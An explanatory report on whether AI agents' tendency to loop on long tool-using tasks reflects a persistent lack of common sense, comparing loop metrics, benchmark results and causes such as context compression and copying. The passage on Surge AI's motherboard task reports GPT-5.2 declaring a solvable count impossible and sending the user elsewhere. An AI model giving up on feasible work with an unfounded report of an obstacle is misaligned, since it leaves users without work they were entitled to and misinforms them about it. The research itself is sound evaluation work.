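# Whether AI agents' lack of common sense on long tasks is persistent or shrinking

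## What does it mean to say that an AI agent lacks common sense?

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser or a database, and receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. Companies use agents for programming, customer support and other office work, and a single task can take hundreds of actions. On long tasks, agents sometimes repeat an action that has already failed, where a person would stop and try something else. Some critics call this a lack of common sense and doubt that language models will ever overcome it. Others expect it to fade as models improve. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people have used "common sense" to mean quite different things.

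The software company Funnel ran into the problem with an internal agent that answers questions from company data. In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, Armin Catovic (2026) described a test in which Funnel randomly assigned each new task to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). GLM-5.2 sent the same SQL query (a request to a database) 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, even though the query worked every time. In one case the model was trying to get more data from a tool that only ever displayed a 20-row preview, so repeating the query could not help.

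Each query, together with the rows it returned, is a step, and the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is a trajectory. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at one time. When a trajectory outgrows it, the harness has to drop or summarise the older steps.

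Funnel's harness was responsible for a good part of the trouble. Some of the saved instructions named nonexistent database tables, some tool descriptions were ambiguous, and there were no safeguards against repeated calls. But Opus 4.8 got past most of these problems with the same setup. It averaged 11 tool calls per task against 19 for GLM-5.2, which took 14% longer to finish even though each of its responses arrived in less than half the time. Both the model and the harness mattered, but two bad runs at one company can't show how much each contributed.

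Catovic adds that GLM-5.2 now runs well and that Funnel has since moved on to GLM-5.3. The obvious way to look for a trend is to compare successive releases of one model family on a fixed task. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, did this with a coding test of 63 runs. GLM-5.3 completed 50, eight more than GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 5 completed eight more than Opus 4.8. This is progress, but the number of completed runs doesn't show whether the failed ones ended in a hundred identical queries or in a single bad decision.

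### What researchers have meant by common sense

In 1959, the computer scientist John McCarthy raised the problem that some things obvious to people are very hard to spell out for a machine. The problem's best-known advocates today, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, define common sense in *AI's hardest problem?* as the basic knowledge we expect of any ordinary person, such as that people dislike losing money, or that a wallet holds money and fits in a pocket. Much of their work concerns objects, space and time. They also care about consequences, since a machine with this sort of knowledge could foresee the results of its own actions.

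Marcus and Davis's fullest recent statement, *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* (January 2025), argues that three ways researchers have hoped to supply the missing knowledge are all inadequate. The first, physical simulation of the kind used in video games, works only when the task is to predict something, the physical model and the measurements are accurate, and a precise prediction is useful. The second, video generation, produces convincing pictures without any reliable grasp of the objects in them. The third is to train language models on enough text that common sense emerges. Of the mistakes these models make, Marcus and Davis write that "any one example can be fixed, but examples keep rolling in." They grant that newer models had stopped making the particular mistakes they had collected from GPT-3 in 2020, but they found others, such as placing an astronaut on the far side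 of the moon with the earth in view.

Marcus and Davis then applied this to agents, citing a test of 175 simulated office tasks in which the best model of the time completed 24%. One agent, told to write its answers to a ".docx" file, filled it with plain text because nobody had told it that ".docx" means a Word document. Another could not find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it gave a different user that colleague's name. Marcus and Davis concluded that agents would not work well until AI made major progress on common sense, which might require rebuilding the field's methods from scratch.

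In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, published on Astral Codex Ten in the GPT-3 era, Scott Alexander questioned how much a list of silly mistakes proves. He took Marcus to be arguing that anything with a model of the world would never make such mistakes, so a system that makes them must lack the faculty altogether. Alexander replied that people don't have a clean model of the world either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. If he is right, common sense comes in degrees, and a machine could acquire more of it without a new component. Examples also don't show how common errors are. Someone who searches hard enough will find a foolish error in any system, so new examples can keep appearing even as errors become much rarer.

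Marcus has since softened his position a little. In April 2026 Marcus (2026), in *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)*, still held that agents often make silly mistakes even at tasks they are good at, and that the radical advances needed to change AI's effect on work could be a decade or more away. Five months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 99% with a different harness. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and accepted that it builds symbolic models of the world, which he had urged the field to pursue for nearly a decade. He now thought the key question was how robust that ability is, and suspected that the model would still have plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is more skeptical. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*,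 reports that he considers large language models a dead end and has founded a company to build "world models" instead.

Marcus and Davis start from what people know. Surge AI, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training and testing agents, started from what agents get wrong. In late 2025 it gave nine models 150 customer-support tasks at an imaginary computer shop and sorted their failures into a ranking of skills. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, set out five levels, from the most basic upwards:

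| Level | Skill | A failure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool use | Nova 1 Pro entered "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID |
| 2 | Planning | Mistral Medium put a product's name where the search required its ID, without looking the ID up first |
| 3 | Adaptability | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop did not carry the cards |
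| 4 | Groundedness | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
| 5 | Common-sense reasoning | GPT-5 did not class a refund request as a return, although the customer mentioned that the package had arrived |

Weaker models mostly failed at the bottom of this ranking, while the strongest mostly failed near the top. Surge describes the top level as the ability to reason sensibly about unfamiliar situations, and admits the concept has no clean definition. It also leaves open whether developers can train common sense as a set of separate skills or whether it emerges from broad training.

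When Ritchie and colleagues added newer releases in December 2025, scores rose from 57% for GPT-5 to 61% for GPT-5.2, and from 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. They infer that training closes the gaps at the lower levels while the lack of common sense persists. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. They support the ranking with chosen examples and leave counting the failures at each level to future work, so these results don't show whether common-sense failures became rarer, or by how much.

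### A narrower working meaning

Marcus and Davis's notion of common sense is too broad for tracking a trend across releases, since it covers things like pendulums and wallets, and Surge's top level is too vague. A narrower definition fits the behaviour in dispute, in which an agent shows common sense on a task when it notices that an approach is not working, draws the obvious inference, and changes course. This definition spans more than one level of Surge's ranking, because noticing and adjusting belong to adaptability, while the inference often needs what Surge calls common sense.

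At Funnel, GLM-5.2 would have had to notice that the second result contained nothing new and infer that the tool was showing a preview. Then it could have asked for the next batch of rows, or told the user that it couldn't get them.

In February 2026, Surge AI described a very similar problem in a later version of the imaginary computer shop. The agent had to find the most popular of four motherboards by counting recent orders, with a search tool that returned at most 10 orders per call. All four searches hit the limit. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed this and kept searching for orders before the earliest date in the previous batch until the results ran out. GPT-5.2 also noticed the limit, but it concluded that the count was impossible and told the user to request a report from a colleague. GPT-5.2 therefore failed at the inference, although it had noticed the problem and never repeated itself.

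### Why repetition is only a proxy

Researchers like to measure repetition because a program can count it. They call it a loop when it yields no new information or progress, though studies use different cutoffs. The count can overstate or understate how much an agent lacks common sense.

An agent can loop for reasons that have little to do with common sense. If the harness has dropped the record of an earlier failure to save space, the agent will try the same thing again, as would a person working from the same notes. The wording of the record also matters, because harnesses normally add a failed call to the text the model reads next, and language models tend strongly to copy what they have just read. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested this on small models and found that the worst harness in the study multiplied exact repeats by 2.6 but left task success unchanged. Since repeats can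 more than double without affecting success, counting them is an unreliable way to measure an agent's judgment.

Missing knowledge can produce loops too. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) followed Google's Gemma model as it wrote programs in OCaml, a less common programming language. In 92% of the failed versions, the code did not compile. On one problem the model was stuck for 14 rounds, and for much of that time it alternated between exact copies of two earlier attempts. Once it identified the error in its OCaml, the method it had chosen at the start passed every test. But a sensible programmer who didn't know the language would be unlikely to submit the same broken code again, so this case involves both missing knowledge and a lack of common sense.

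Harnesses can also hide loops. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system for *AndroidWorld*, a test of agents that operate a phone. The system watches for repeated actions on the same screen and first warns the model. If the model then fails to reach a new screen, the system marks the current subgoal as failed and forces a new plan. A low loop count in this setup is a result of both the model and the harness, so we can infer little from it about how often the model would loop on its own.

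An agent can also be stuck without repeating an action exactly. In one example from *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a benchmark that changes what an agent's tools do partway through its work, Qwen 3.6 27B's file-search tool stopped returning files. The model kept calling it with new search patterns, reasoning that the file's name might have a numeric suffix. Larger models do this too. In Surge's February tests, GPT-5.2 sent nine different searches for help with a monitor, all too specific, and got no results. Searching for the single word "monitor" would have found the guide. A metric that counts identical calls would find no loops in either run.

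In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the gap between two anonymised models depends heavily on which kind of repetition is counted. Model E made the same call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of attempts, and its written reasoning barely changed from one step to the next in 55.3%. For Model F, which usually failed by giving up, the figures were 12.4% and 3.6%. Model E therefore repeated actions a little over twice as often as Model F, but repeated its reasoning about fifteen times as often.

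### What each position predicts

The two positions are easier to test once they commit to something measurable. If the gap is shrinking, newer releases should

- (a) get stuck less often on a task that stays the same,
- (b) recover more often once they are stuck,
- (c) come closer to the way people perform on that task, and
- (d) keep these gains in settings that are unfamiliar to them.

If the gap is persistent, at least (b) or (d) should stay flat.

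Prediction (a) concerns the loop rate, the share of attempts that contain at least one loop. Prediction (b) concerns the recovery rate, the share of those looping attempts that still end in success. The two can come apart. Suppose an older release loops in 40 of 100 attempts and rescues 10 of them, while a newer one loops in 12 and rescues 3. Users lose 9 attempts to loops where they used to lose 30, which is a large practical gain. The recovery rate is 25% in both cases, so the newer release is better at staying out of trouble and no better at getting out of it. (Even this is open to argument. The 12 remaining loops may come from harder situations, and then a flat recovery rate would conceal some improvement.)

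Testing prediction (c) requires figures for people on the same task, because an agent that loops less often than it used to can still do far worse than a person who would have stopped at the second identical result.

Marcus and Davis's argument applies most directly to (d). If developers fix one example at a time, scores on familiar tasks will rise whether or not the agent has improved more generally, and the old failures will return when the setting changes. If Alexander is right, the gains should carry over to new settings, at least in part. An agent that improved on (a), (b) and (c) but not (d) would be far more useful than its predecessors, though Marcus's criticism would still have some merit.

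## How is unproductive repetition detected and counted?

Any sensible rule would catch GLM-5.2 sending the same query 254 times, but most repetition is milder, such as an agent returning to a page it has already seen or switching between two screens for a while before moving on. Researchers have to decide when ordinary searching becomes a loop, and their definitions differ so much that the same behaviour can count as a loop in one study and as normal in another.

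### Four definitions of a loop

*TIDE*, which introduced a set of measures for agents in February 2026, treats each attempt as a path through states of the environment. A cycle is a stretch of the path that starts and ends in the same state, with no state appearing twice in between. An action that changes nothing is a cycle by itself. A cycle counts as a loop only if the agent immediately repeats exactly the same cycle, because an agent may go back to a page once to try a different link.

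In symbols, suppose state i is identical to state j, and state j to state k. If the agent takes the same actions through the same states from j to k as it did from i to j, the second cycle is a loop with a length of k − j actions. Then

loop ratio = sum of the lengths of all loops ÷ total number of actions

The first pass doesn't count as repetition. *TIDE* adds up the numerator and the denominator separately across all of a model's attempts before dividing, so longer attempts have more weight.

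*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a step whose tool call and result both match those of any earlier step in the same attempt. The calls can differ in spacing and argument order, but the results must match character for character. An attempt counts towards the loop rate if it has at least one looping action. We'll call this the exact-repeat rule.

In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), models play a game in which they must get from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. Under its revisit rule, the simplest of the four, a game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once.

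OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, checks for stuck agents while they work. It flags an agent when the same action brings the same result four times in a row. Other triggers include an action that ends in an error three times and six rounds of alternation between the same two steps.

Suppose an agent starts on page A and follows the path A-B-A-B-A-C, which takes five clicks. A second agent follows A-B-A-C, returning to A only once.

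| Rule | A-B-A-B-A-C | A-B-A-C |
|---|---|---|
| Loop ratio (*TIDE*) | 2/5 | 0 |
| Exact repeats (Chen and colleagues) | 2 looping actions | none |
| Revisits (Ziomek and colleagues) | loop | loop |
| Stuck flag (OpenHands) | no flag | no flag |

On the longer route, the agent completes the cycle A-B-A and immediately repeats it, so two of its five clicks belong to a loop. The exact-repeat rule also marks two clicks, the second to open B and the second to open A. The agent started on A, so its first return is the first click that opens A. The alternation is far too short to trigger the stuck flag. On the shorter route, the agent tries B, comes back and tries C, as a sensible person would after a wrong turn, and only the revisit rule records a loop.

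The first row needs a caveat, because the pseudocode printed in *TIDE* counts fewer kinds of repetition than the paper's formula. Read literally, the pseudocode gives 0 for the longer route, since the overlapping cycle B-A-B replaces A-B-A as the last recorded cycle. It would count only repeated actions that leave the state unchanged. If the published ratios come from code that works this way, they exclude back-and-forth movement.

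The differences are just as large on real data. Chen and colleagues applied five counts to the same runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. With the full history in view, exact repeats appeared in 28.6% of tasks. Near-duplicates appeared in 75.7%. In these, the model called the same tool with slightly edited arguments, or with different arguments that returned an identical result. In 3.3% of tasks, the model switched from one set of arguments to another and back within three calls. Two papers could therefore report rates of 3% and 76% for the same agent behavior.

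The same rule can give different loop rates depending on which calls are counted. When Chen and colleagues added a filter that blocked duplicate calls, the loop rate was 5.7% if they counted only the calls that ran and 46.7% if they also counted the blocked ones. In four other environments, they used each environment's own repeat detector, so their 96.5% figure for Qwen3-8B on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, isn't directly comparable with their CodeGym figures.

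We can't combine a 2025 model's figure from one study with a 2026 model's figure from another to show a trend, because most of the apparent change could come from the studies' different rules for counting repetition. Measuring a trend requires the same rule, task and harness throughout.

### Loop ratios for 17 models

*TIDE* meets that condition within a single study, comparing 17 models in five text environments. BlocksWorld (rearranging stacks of blocks), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) and Sudoku had 100 tasks each. AlfWorld had 140 household chores, and WebShop had 500 requests to find and buy a product. The table gives the loop ratios in percent. An asterisk marks reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they act, and numbers such as "4B" give a model's size in billions of parameters.

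| Model | FrozenLake | BlocksWorld | Sudoku | WebShop | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0 | 15.8 | 22.5 | 36.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking* | 9.8 | 28.5 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 37.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking* | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Phi-4 | 24.3 | 12.3 | 21.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning* | 1.4 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 1.4 |
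| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 3.2 | 14.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.5 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.7 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GLM-4-32B | 5.1 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 | 51.0 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 4.3 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b* | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
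| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The range is enormous. Mistral-7B spent 63.3% of its FrozenLake moves in loops, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% everywhere.

The results in *TIDE* mostly support its conclusion that larger models in a family consistently loop less. Across the Qwen3 (both versions), Llama and GLM models, the larger model looped less in 17 of 20 comparisons with a smaller one. Two of the three exceptions are on FrozenLake, where the loop ratio rose from the smaller model to the larger one, from 5.4% to 9.5% for Llama and from 32.0% to 37.7% for Qwen3-Instruct.

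Reasoning helped much less reliably. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B and Phi-4 each come in a plain version and a reasoning version. In 15 comparisons between the two, the reasoning version looped less in eight and more in seven. With Qwen3-4B, for example, the ratio rose from 15.8% without reasoning to 28.5% with it on BlocksWorld, but fell from 32.0% to 9.8% on FrozenLake.

More looping didn't always go with worse results. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B solved 77% of the BlocksWorld tasks, against 40% for the plain version, though its loop ratio was nearly twice as high. This is probably because solved tasks end early and contribute few actions, so the ratio depends heavily on the failed tasks, which can become more repetitive even as they become rarer. A low ratio doesn't guarantee good results either, since Llama-3.1-8B looped in only 5.4% of its FrozenLake moves but solved just 12% of the tasks.

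These results compare models of different sizes, families and training styles, but they don't follow one line of models through successive releases, so they can't show whether the gap is shrinking. The closest they come is Mistral-7B and the newer Ministral-3-14B, where the FrozenLake ratio fell from 63.3% to 4.3%, but the newer model is also twice the size. The best-performing models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models, have ratios so close to zero that their successors have almost no room to improve.

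*TIDE* also computed the loop ratio from recordings of agents operating phones and computers, using an image model to decide whether two screenshots showed the same state. The ratio can vary widely for the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1.4% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and 21.6% on WindowsAgentArena, a similar set for Windows.

### Counting wasted moves instead of repeats

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for detecting moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, whether or not the agent has made them before. The method needs only the agent's actions and a map of the environment, and it assumes nothing about the agent's reasoning.

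The agent walks around a grid one square at a time and learns at each square which directions are open. Some squares hold tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. The agent has to complete one final task, the goal. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so general knowledge doesn't help. A task is pending once the agent has found it and met its requirements, so the agent only has to walk back and complete it.

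Exploration here means looking for new squares, and exploitation means using what the agent already knows. At each step, the useful destinations depend on the situation:

- If nothing is pending, the agent has to explore, and the useful destinations are the unvisited squares next to those it has visited.
- If the goal is pending, only the goal's square is useful.
- If other tasks are pending and no unvisited squares remain, the squares of those tasks are useful.
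- If other tasks are pending and unvisited squares remain, both kinds of destination are useful.

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. It counts as an exploration error in the first situation, an exploitation error in the second and third, and both in the fourth.

That test alone is too lenient. An agent standing between two useful destinations gets closer to one of them whichever way it walks, so it could pace back and forth forever without an error. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which starts again from zero whenever the agent completes a pending task or enters a new square:

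S = c + e + n

The term c is the number of independent closed circuits in the agent's route since its last progress. It equals the number of different connections the agent has used, minus the number of different squares it has visited, plus one. The term e is the number of crossings beyond two for each connection between squares, added up over all connections, and n is the same sum for visits to each square. Allowing two of each lets an agent walk into a dead end and back out without a penalty. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

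In one of their examples, a search for repeated cycles misses errors that the stale score catches. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor it has already explored and walks north, back, south, back, north, back, south. The stale score after each move is 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, so the last four moves are errors. The loop ratio is 0 because the trips north and south are different cycles and the agent never makes the same one twice in a row. The exact-repeat rule does better and marks the last three moves.

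But that rule also misses some errors. If the goal is pending and the agent walks back the way it came, away from the goal, every step is an error. Yet these steps need not repeat any earlier call, because the agent has not walked that path in this direction before.

The exact-repeat rule can be stricter than the stale score. If an agent walks twice around a block of four squares it already knows, the stale score rises only on the two moves that complete a lap. The exact-repeat rule marks all four moves of the second lap, and the loop ratio is 4/8.

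Park and colleagues tested 13 models and found that exploration errors (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between them, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. The strong link with exploration errors is partly due to the task's design, since an agent that never finds the goal can't complete the task. When the harness added a summary of visited squares, unvisited neighbours and pending tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%. The models could already have worked out everything in the summary from their own history.

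The method's main weakness is that it requires a complete map. On a grid, a program can calculate whether a step brings the agent closer to something useful, but nobody can calculate how far a search query is from the answer to a customer's question. For most office work, researchers can therefore only count repeats.

### What the counts get wrong

Some repetition is necessary. An agent waiting for a program to finish has to keep checking whether it is done, and will get the same answer until it is. The exact-repeat rule counts every unchanged answer after the first as a looping action, and the agent is flagged as stuck at the fourth. A benchmark that applies one rule to every tool makes no exception for this kind of waiting, but commercial tools do. OpenRouter's loop detector for agents lets developers relax it for a tool that "repeats harmlessly" and specify which inputs make two calls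 the same.

Counting a repeated call only when it returns an identical result keeps many legitimate checks out of the count. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, with its full history in view, made more repeated calls that returned something new (8.9% of its actions) than exact repeats (6.6%). They call the repeats with new results productive, which may be too generous. The odds of failure were 2.0 times as high in tasks with such calls as in tasks without them, compared with 1.6 times for exact repeats. Harder tasks may require more checking, but a new result doesn't prove that the call was worth making.

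A repeat can also be useful when nothing has changed, if the result is noisy. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed budget of simulated laboratory tests, in which a high reading could mean a good candidate or just luck. The models had to choose between trying new candidates and re-testing promising ones. Three spent most of the budget on re-testing, though they re-tested less when given a list of untried candidates. On computer-generated data, another model re-tested too little and trusted single readings too readily, and all five made a worse final choice than a simple script. A loop detector could at best have flagged the excessive re-testing, and it would have given a better score to the model that re-tested too little.

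Counting only exact repeats misses reworded ones. Counting near-duplicates would catch more of them, but in Chen and colleagues' full-history runs, near-duplicates were more common in the tasks Qwen3-8B solved than in those it failed, so a looser rule mostly picks up ordinary searching. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses a more sensible standard to label an agent's actions. The first reasonable attempt that fails can count as exploration if the failure is informative, while further attempts along the same ruled-out path, without meaningful change, count as noise. Under this standard, most of GPT-5.2's nine over-specific searches for help with a monitor would probably be noise. But somebody has to judge when a path is ruled out and which changes are meaningful, and two judges may not agree.

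Step limits also distort the figures. In the Wikipedia game, a model stops when it reaches the target, while a losing model always uses all 30 clicks, so lost games have far more opportunities for a revisit. Looping and losing would therefore be somewhat linked even if looping did no harm. Loops also become more likely as an attempt goes on. Chen and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-8B's full-history runs, looping actions made up 2.3% of steps 1–5 and 13.9% of steps 16–20. Raising the limit will therefore usually raise the loop rate, even if the model is unchanged. It is fairer to compare models at the same point in an attempt, as Chen and colleagues did to check that their training method had done more than shorten the attempts.

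An agent can also keep its loop rate low by doing very little. Chen and colleagues show that if each action has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, an agent that averages no more than ε looping actions per task can average at most ε/δ actions per task. For example, with a one-in-five chance of a repeat and an average of half a looping action per task, the agent can average at most 2.5 actions. Model F's lower rate of repeated calls, described earlier, is hardly evidence of better judgment, since it usually gave up. Loop rates should be reported with success rates and step counts.

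The hardest problem in looking for a trend is that better models get further. A weak model may spend its whole attempt stuck on the first obstacle, while a stronger one passes it and gets stuck on something the weak model never reached, so their loop rates come from different situations. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own measure, since an agent's early moves determine which situations it faces later, and they advise against ranking models by error rates alone.

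*Feedback That Backfires* gives every model the same test items. Each item contains a task's goal, a few successful steps, a call that has just failed and the error message. A fixed procedure creates the failed call by damaging a correct one, for instance by dropping a required argument or making a tool's name plural. Larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so testing each model on its own mistakes would have mixed up the effects of model size and item difficulty. One limitation of this design is that the models respond to mistakes they didn't make. Another is that a single moment in a task can't show whether an agent that repeats the call once would repeat it a hundred times.

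## Why do agents repeat actions that have already failed?

An agent can avoid repeating a failed action only if it has a record of the failure, acts on that record, and has something else to try. Some causes of repetition lie in the harness, where a better model can do little about them, and others lie in the model itself.

One cause is careless programming. Harnesses normally stop a run when it reaches a limit on turns, time or spending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how a harness can keep calling the model and its tools forever if some path through the code has none of these limits. A better model might trigger this bug less often but wouldn't fix it.

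### Lost records

Chen and colleagues measured how often an agent loops when the harness replaces the older steps of a long trajectory with a summary. They ran Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks, with and without this compression. Whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 English words), the harness kept the instructions and the six most recent messages and asked the model to summarise the rest while preserving exact values, results and the actions it had taken. Compression still raised the loop rate under the exact-repeat rule from 29.0% to 57.3%, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

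Compression changes many things at once, so Chen and colleagues also tried removing only the record of the latest completed call and its result. At 300 points in compressed runs, each just before Qwen3-8B chose an action, they sampled the next action eight times with that record in the history and eight times without it. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of the samples with the record and 48.8% of those without it. Nothing else differed, so the missing record must have caused the extra repeats.

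They also looked at 150 moments when the model had looped. When shown only the history from before it first made the repeated call, the model chose that call 73.7% of the time. Adding a note that it had proposed the call without running it made almost no difference (73.9%), but the full history, which showed that it had run the call, cut the figure to 16.5%. At 80 other moments, where repeating a call was reasonable because its result had already changed once, the full history reduced repetition much less, from 68.4% to 51.7%. Even a small model can therefore distinguish, to some extent, between finished calls and those worth checking again, provided it can see what it has done.

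Compression raised the loop rate of six of the seven models that Chen and colleagues ran with and without it. The table gives the loop rates in percent. The harness compressed the Gemini models' shorter histories at 1,400 tokens, so those rows aren't comparable with the others.

| Model | Full history | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 42.9 |
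| Qwen3-32B | 26.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 34.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looped the least of the three Gemini models with its full history, but its looping rate rose by the largest proportion when that history was compressed. Chen and colleagues report that the rate rose by a factor of 2.9, from 21.3% on all tasks with full history to 61.9% on the 139 tasks long enough to trigger compression. This overstates the effect of compression, because long tasks produce more loops anyway. On those 139 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 33.1% of the time with its full history, so the rate rose by a factor of 1.9. On the same comparison, the rate rose from 46.5% to 65.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash and from 40.8% to 47.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

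A plausible explanation is that stronger models make better use of their history, so they are affected more when the harness removes it. Llama-3.1-8B, which looped just as often with or without its history, may have been making little use of it.

Looping runs also failed more often. With compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 85% and 68%. But a hard task can produce both a loop and a failure, so these gaps alone don't show that the loops caused the failures.

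Better models won't remove this cause completely, because no model can consult a record that the harness has deleted. The limits in these tests were tiny, though, and a model with a larger context window can work much longer before the harness has to delete anything. But people will also give better models longer tasks, which will fill the larger windows too.

### Records that go unused

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs even when its full history was in context. When the harness compressed the context by summarising earlier calls, the model repeated a call that was still there word for word in 25.2% of runs. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Compression seems to add new loops without removing most of the old ones.

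More careful record-keeping hardly helped. Chen and colleagues tried six other styles of summary, and the loop rate stayed between 50.0% and 62.7%. The rate was highest with a summary that listed the actions already tried.

The filter that blocked duplicate calls and returned the earlier result with a warning didn't stop Qwen3-8B from trying to repeat them either. With the filter, the model proposed calls it had already run in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it. It took almost as many steps (14.7 against 15.0) and solved about as many tasks (25.3% against 25.1%).

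Much larger models can ignore feedback too. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), a manual review of 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview found 13 in which the model kept taking invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. In 27 of the 47, it had gathered relevant information but failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight.

Sometimes an agent notices a problem and still can't fix it. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) tests agents that move around an environment and get information from the people in it. In one run, an agent wrote at round 81, "I keep dropping off the platform", and planned a more direct approach. Its adjustments led to the same fall, and it was still looking for a way at round 100. The agent passed the first part of our test for common sense by recognizing that its approach wasn't working, but it never worked out why. On another task in the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra ended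 without the answer it needed, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon got the answer from the same starting position. One task isn't enough to judge which model is better at recovering, but it shows that frontier models still sometimes fail to recover.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined this problem in simple grid worlds by separately estimating what a model believed about its situation and how it valued each action. The results suggest that some failures come from how a model turns information into action rather than from a lack of information. If so, a larger context window won't help with these failures, but training might.

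### Copying from the history

Language models tend to copy recent text, probably because they first learn by predicting how a text continues. *Feedback That Backfires* measured this tendency in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The average probability they assigned to a call, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 before it was tried to 0.54 after it failed.

The models might simply have misread the error message. To check, the study also ran a version in which the tool acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The total change in log-probability is then the sum of two parts:

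copying effect = log P(call | attempt and neutral reply) − log P(call | no attempt yet)

message effect = log P(call | attempt and error message) − log P(call | attempt and neutral reply)

Copying accounted for 83% of the total. The error message had a small, inconsistent effect, making a repeat slightly more likely in office tasks and slightly less likely in program repair.

Chen and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that a record makes a repeat much *less* likely. The difference is probably mostly due to the choice of test items. *Feedback That Backfires* used artificial mistakes that the models would rarely have made themselves, so a record had little repetition to prevent. Chen and colleagues used calls that the model had picked and would have picked again. When *Feedback That Backfires* let the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B make its own mistakes, the two studies agreed.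 With the usual history, 31% of the model's failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures. The harness that deleted each failure multiplied that share by 2.6, to 80%, because the model always chose its most likely output and so made the same call when its history hadn't changed.

The harness can keep the information about a failure while removing the failed call that the model might repeat. Replacing the call with a short description of the error cut exact repeats from 31% to 16%, and blocking the call's exact text cut them to 8%. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition.

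Within each model family, the larger model copied less, although it was no better at reading the error message. This suggests that copying will decrease as models grow, but the study tested no models above 1.7 billion parameters, which is far smaller than a frontier model.

Similarly, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models choosing between options with different payoffs tended to pick the action that appeared most often in their history, even when the history also showed a better one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of training it to imitate text, weakened this tendency in a model with 2 billion parameters but did not remove it.

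### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

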